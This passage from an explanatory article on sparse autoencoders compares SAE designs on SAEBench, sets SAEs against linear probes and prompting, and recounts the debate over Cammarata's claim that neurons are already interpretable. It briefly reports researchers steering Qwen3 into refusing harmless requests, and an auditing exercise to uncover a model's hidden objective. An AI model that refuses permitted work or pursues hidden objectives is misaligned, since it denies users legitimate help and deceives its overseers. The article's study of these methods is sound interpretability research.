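Better reconstruction predicted better scores only at the bottom of the ranking, where ReLU reconstructed worst and also came last on four other measures. At low L0, the ranking by loss recovered, from best to worst, was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Matryoshka came fifth even though it scored best on five measures. P-annealing beat Gated SAEs on absorption but reconstructed less well. Between an L0 of 100 and 500, all the types except p-annealing and ReLU reconstructed about equally well, so reconstruction could predict little about how their other scores differed.

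*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found a starker mismatch on artificial data with known features. Three of the four designs it tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

Wider SAEs generally recovered more of the loss and got better interpretability scores, but in most designs they showed more feature absorption and did worse at removing spurious correlations. In Matryoshka SAEs, absorption rose only slightly with width, and correlation removal generally improved. The pattern in correlation removal remained when the researchers varied how many latents they zeroed, which suggests that it didn't arise just because 20 latents are a smaller share of a wide SAE. The wide SAEs trained on the same amount of data as the narrow ones, though, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

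No single L0 suited every task. Results on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation were best at values above 400, well outside the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, which is lower than the roughly 200 *Sparse but Wrong* suggests for the same layer of the same model.

These results also depend on the language model. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs showed no advantage at removing spurious correlations. The researchers suspect that such a small model represents professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work. Even on Gemma 2 2B, the unlearning scores come from a single set of questions, because the model did too poorly on the others for unlearning to be tested.

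### Simpler methods for detecting a concept

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks. For someone choosing a tool, how SAEs compare with simpler methods matters more than the choice between TopK and JumpReLU.

In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAEs with linear probes for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts not seen in training. The SAEs did worse than the probes, which also took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team announced that it was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority for the time being.

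A linear probe learns one weight for each entry of the activation vector, so it can use any direction in activation space. A classifier built on SAE latents is limited to the information in those latents. If the SAE leaves part of "harmful intent" in its reconstruction error, the classifier cannot use that part, whichever latents it is built on. Absorption can also make a classifier that relies on a general latent miss cases where more specific latents fire instead.

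A different activation function would probably not have made the SAEs perform as well as the probe. The team was already using JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 penalty, one of the best designs for reconstruction, so L1 shrinkage is unlikely to explain the result. A Matryoshka loss might have reduced absorption. But every SAE leaves out some information, and none of these designs removes the advantage of a probe trained on labelled examples of what we want to detect.

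*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a broader study. It objects that earlier reports of SAE successes, such as removing bias from a classifier or stopping a model from writing regular expressions, each examined a single example and that their baselines varied in rigour. It therefore compared classifiers built on SAE latents with ordinary ones across many datasets, mainly using Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs. The SAE classifiers sometimes won on a particular dataset, but the researchers found no way of combining SAEs with standard methods that consistently beat a combination of standard methods alone. SAEs also looked promising for finding spurious correlations and mislabelled data, but simple baselines achieved similar results.

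In a follow-up post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they had wanted SAEs to beat the baseline and were repeatedly fooled at first by promising results. The improvements disappeared once they had worked hard on the baseline. They also conclude that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about, which agrees with SAEBench.

### Steering

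To steer a model with an SAE, a researcher raises a latent's activation as the model generates text, which adds more of that latent's decoder direction to the model's activations. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared this method with other ways of making Gemma 2 models write about a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and the SAEs, which were again JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, were not competitive.

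The choice of latent may have mattered more than the activation function. A latent's label usually reflects its encoder direction, but steering uses its decoder direction. A latent that reliably detects mentions of Paris won't necessarily make the model talk about Paris. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* that selecting latents by their effect on the output makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. If so, much of the failure at steering came from how researchers picked latents, which they can fix without retraining.

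*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* reports successfully steering Alibaba's Qwen3 models with latents from JumpReLU SAEs. The researchers chose latents that fire often and strongly on the words of a refusal, and used them to push the models towards refusing requests, including harmless ones. They counted any response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so a garbled refusal could score the same as a sensible one.

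### A medical test with an L1 SAE

The clearest case where the SAE itself may be the problem comes from medicine. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard that needed urgent attention. The model missed 79 of the 144. Yet a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly, scoring 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since the activations contained the information, the question was whether an intervention could get the model to act on it.

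The SAE test used a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty and 16,384 latents, trained on the model's middle layer. Of these latents, 3,695 were associated with hazards, and the top 20 were each held at their average level in cases the model got right. This corrected none of the 79 errors and spoiled none of the 65 correct detections. Doubling the levels or using random latents also changed nothing.

This result is weak evidence about SAEs in general. The training set had 62,662 activation vectors, or fewer than four per latent, compared with the billions used for Gemma Scope. On average, 1,455 latents were active per token, so adjusting 20 latents affects a tiny part of the reconstruction, and a latent that is active alongside over a thousand others is unlikely to represent a hazard by itself. The target levels also appear to have been averages over all the tokens in a case, including those where the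 latent was off, which would make them low.

Another part of the experiment suggests that the intervention was too weak. When Basu and colleagues added a random direction to the activations at a later layer, seven of the 79 errors disappeared, more than when they intervened on the hazard latents.

A different SAE could plausibly have changed the result here. A TopK SAE with 50 active latents would have concentrated more of the signal in each latent. A heavier L1 penalty would have done some of that too, and more training data probably matters more than either. It's much less clear that a better SAE would have corrected most of the errors. The best method tried on this model added a direction computed from the model's own correct and incorrect cases. It fixed 19 of the 79 errors but turned four correct detections into errors.

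### The case for exploration

All these tests start with a concept the researcher already has in mind. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this explains why the evidence looks so contradictory. SAEs may be weak tools for acting on known concepts but powerful ones for discovering unknown concepts. To train a probe for harmful intent, someone has to think of that concept and collect labelled examples. An SAE needs no labels, so it can find concepts nobody thought to look for. The paper suggests uses in auditing, safety, and the social and health sciences.

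The argument is sound within its limits, and it fits the negative results. But an SAE's quality is harder to judge when the goal is to find unknown concepts, because nobody can count the ones it missed. Simple baselines can be strong here too. In one exercise where teams had to uncover a model's hidden objective, ordinary semantic search of the training data did well.

The choice of design matters differently for exploration, where misleading latents, such as an animal latent that fails to activate on dogs, are a bigger concern than the last few percent of reconstruction. Two training runs also find partly different latents, so someone looking for unknown features has a reason to train more than one SAE, whatever the activation function.

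### What current releases use

Most recent releases use some form of threshold. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for its Gemma 3 models even after Smith and colleagues' team had stepped back from fundamental SAE research. Gemma Scope 2 keeps JumpReLU and adds Matryoshka training, which Google DeepMind says helps the SAEs find more useful concepts and corrects flaws in the first Gemma Scope.

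The June 2026 release for Qwen3 also uses JumpReLU. It covers three sites in every layer of the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, and some layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Its makers say they chose JumpReLU because of the earlier benchmark results and because, unlike TopK, it lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

The SAEs' training settings may discourage the variation in L0 between tokens that their makers wanted. The paper gives the loss as a plain L0 penalty, but the penalty weight was fixed at 1.0 for every SAE, while the target L0 was 80 for some and 160 for others. The target must therefore enter the loss. If the loss penalizes each token for missing the target, as in the formula from *Jumping Ahead* described earlier, it discourages that variation. Doubling the target barely changed the share of variance explained, but it generally reduced the damage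 to the model's predictions. Measuring only variance explained, which is more convenient, would have missed this benefit.

Circuit tracing uses a relative of the SAE called a transcoder. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. This lets researchers follow a computation through the layer one latent at a time. The cross-layer transcoders in Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work use JumpReLU with a tanh penalty, similar to Anthropic's January 2025 recipe.

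Individual researchers often use BatchTopK in the SAEs they release. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, hosts BatchTopK SAEs for OpenAI's gpt-oss and for Qwen3-32B, as well as a collection of Matryoshka SAEs. Researchers now use plain ReLU with L1 mainly as a baseline and in small projects such as the medical study.

### Do we need to take the network apart at all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata challenges the reason for training SAEs. He argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are already the parts we should study, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata helped propose the superposition explanation he now rejects, and he works at Goodfire, an interpretability company whose first public demo paired a chat model with an SAE.

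His best-known example is the image-model neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for foxes and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the same model, InceptionV1. Cammarata reports that with later architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

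He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect related things as it learns. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron combined unrelated things.

For language models, his main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he treats each side, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main role, about 7% have two related roles, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

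Some reports compare the 90% with a figure of 1.7% for the neurons in GPT-2 XL, from Cammarata's 2023 work at OpenAI. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that this exaggerates the change because the two figures measure different things. When Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Comparing the two figures for GPT-2 XL is fairer, and the rise is still very large, but it depends on what counts as one meaning.

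Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that we can make sense of some of what a neuron does without understanding all of it, or what it does in combination with other neurons.

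Chris Potts of Stanford, one of the researchers behind AxBench, called the essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, said people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, according to the same summary. Some OpenAI employees, however, called it a historic moment. Mowshowitz considers it an important update about how models form concepts, but not a sign that interpretability is about to be solved.

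Much of the disagreement is about the word "monosemantic". *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria that researchers use for it, including firing on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detecting one particular concept, and having a single causal role. A unit can meet one criterion without meeting the others. The V-shape neuron fires on a coherent set of inputs, but we can't tell from its activation whether the picture shows a cat or a car, so it isn't a reliable detector of either. An SAE is meant to provide a separate latent for each, which is still useful under Cammarata's reinterpretation.

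If he is right about MLP neurons, SAEs and transcoders for MLP layers lose much of their purpose. Neurons are already part of the model, so they have no reconstruction error, shrinkage or dependence on a random seed, and using them doesn't require choosing an activation function or an L0. Arora and colleagues found neurons to be as sparse as SAE latents and have already traced circuits directly through them.

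The residual stream differs because its individual entries aren't neurons that could each have a function. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, makes a similar distinction in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He regards MLP layers as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects the residual stream to need a method that breaks activations into small subspaces, and attention to need another method. Most of the SAEs in SAEBench and many of those in current releases are trained on the residual stream.

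Blind ratings of neurons and latents from the same MLP layer, with weak activations included, would help settle the question for such layers. Bricken and colleagues came close to this in 2023, and their ratings strongly favoured latents. But their model was tiny, and Cammarata argues that larger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. He plans to give more evidence in a technical companion paper.
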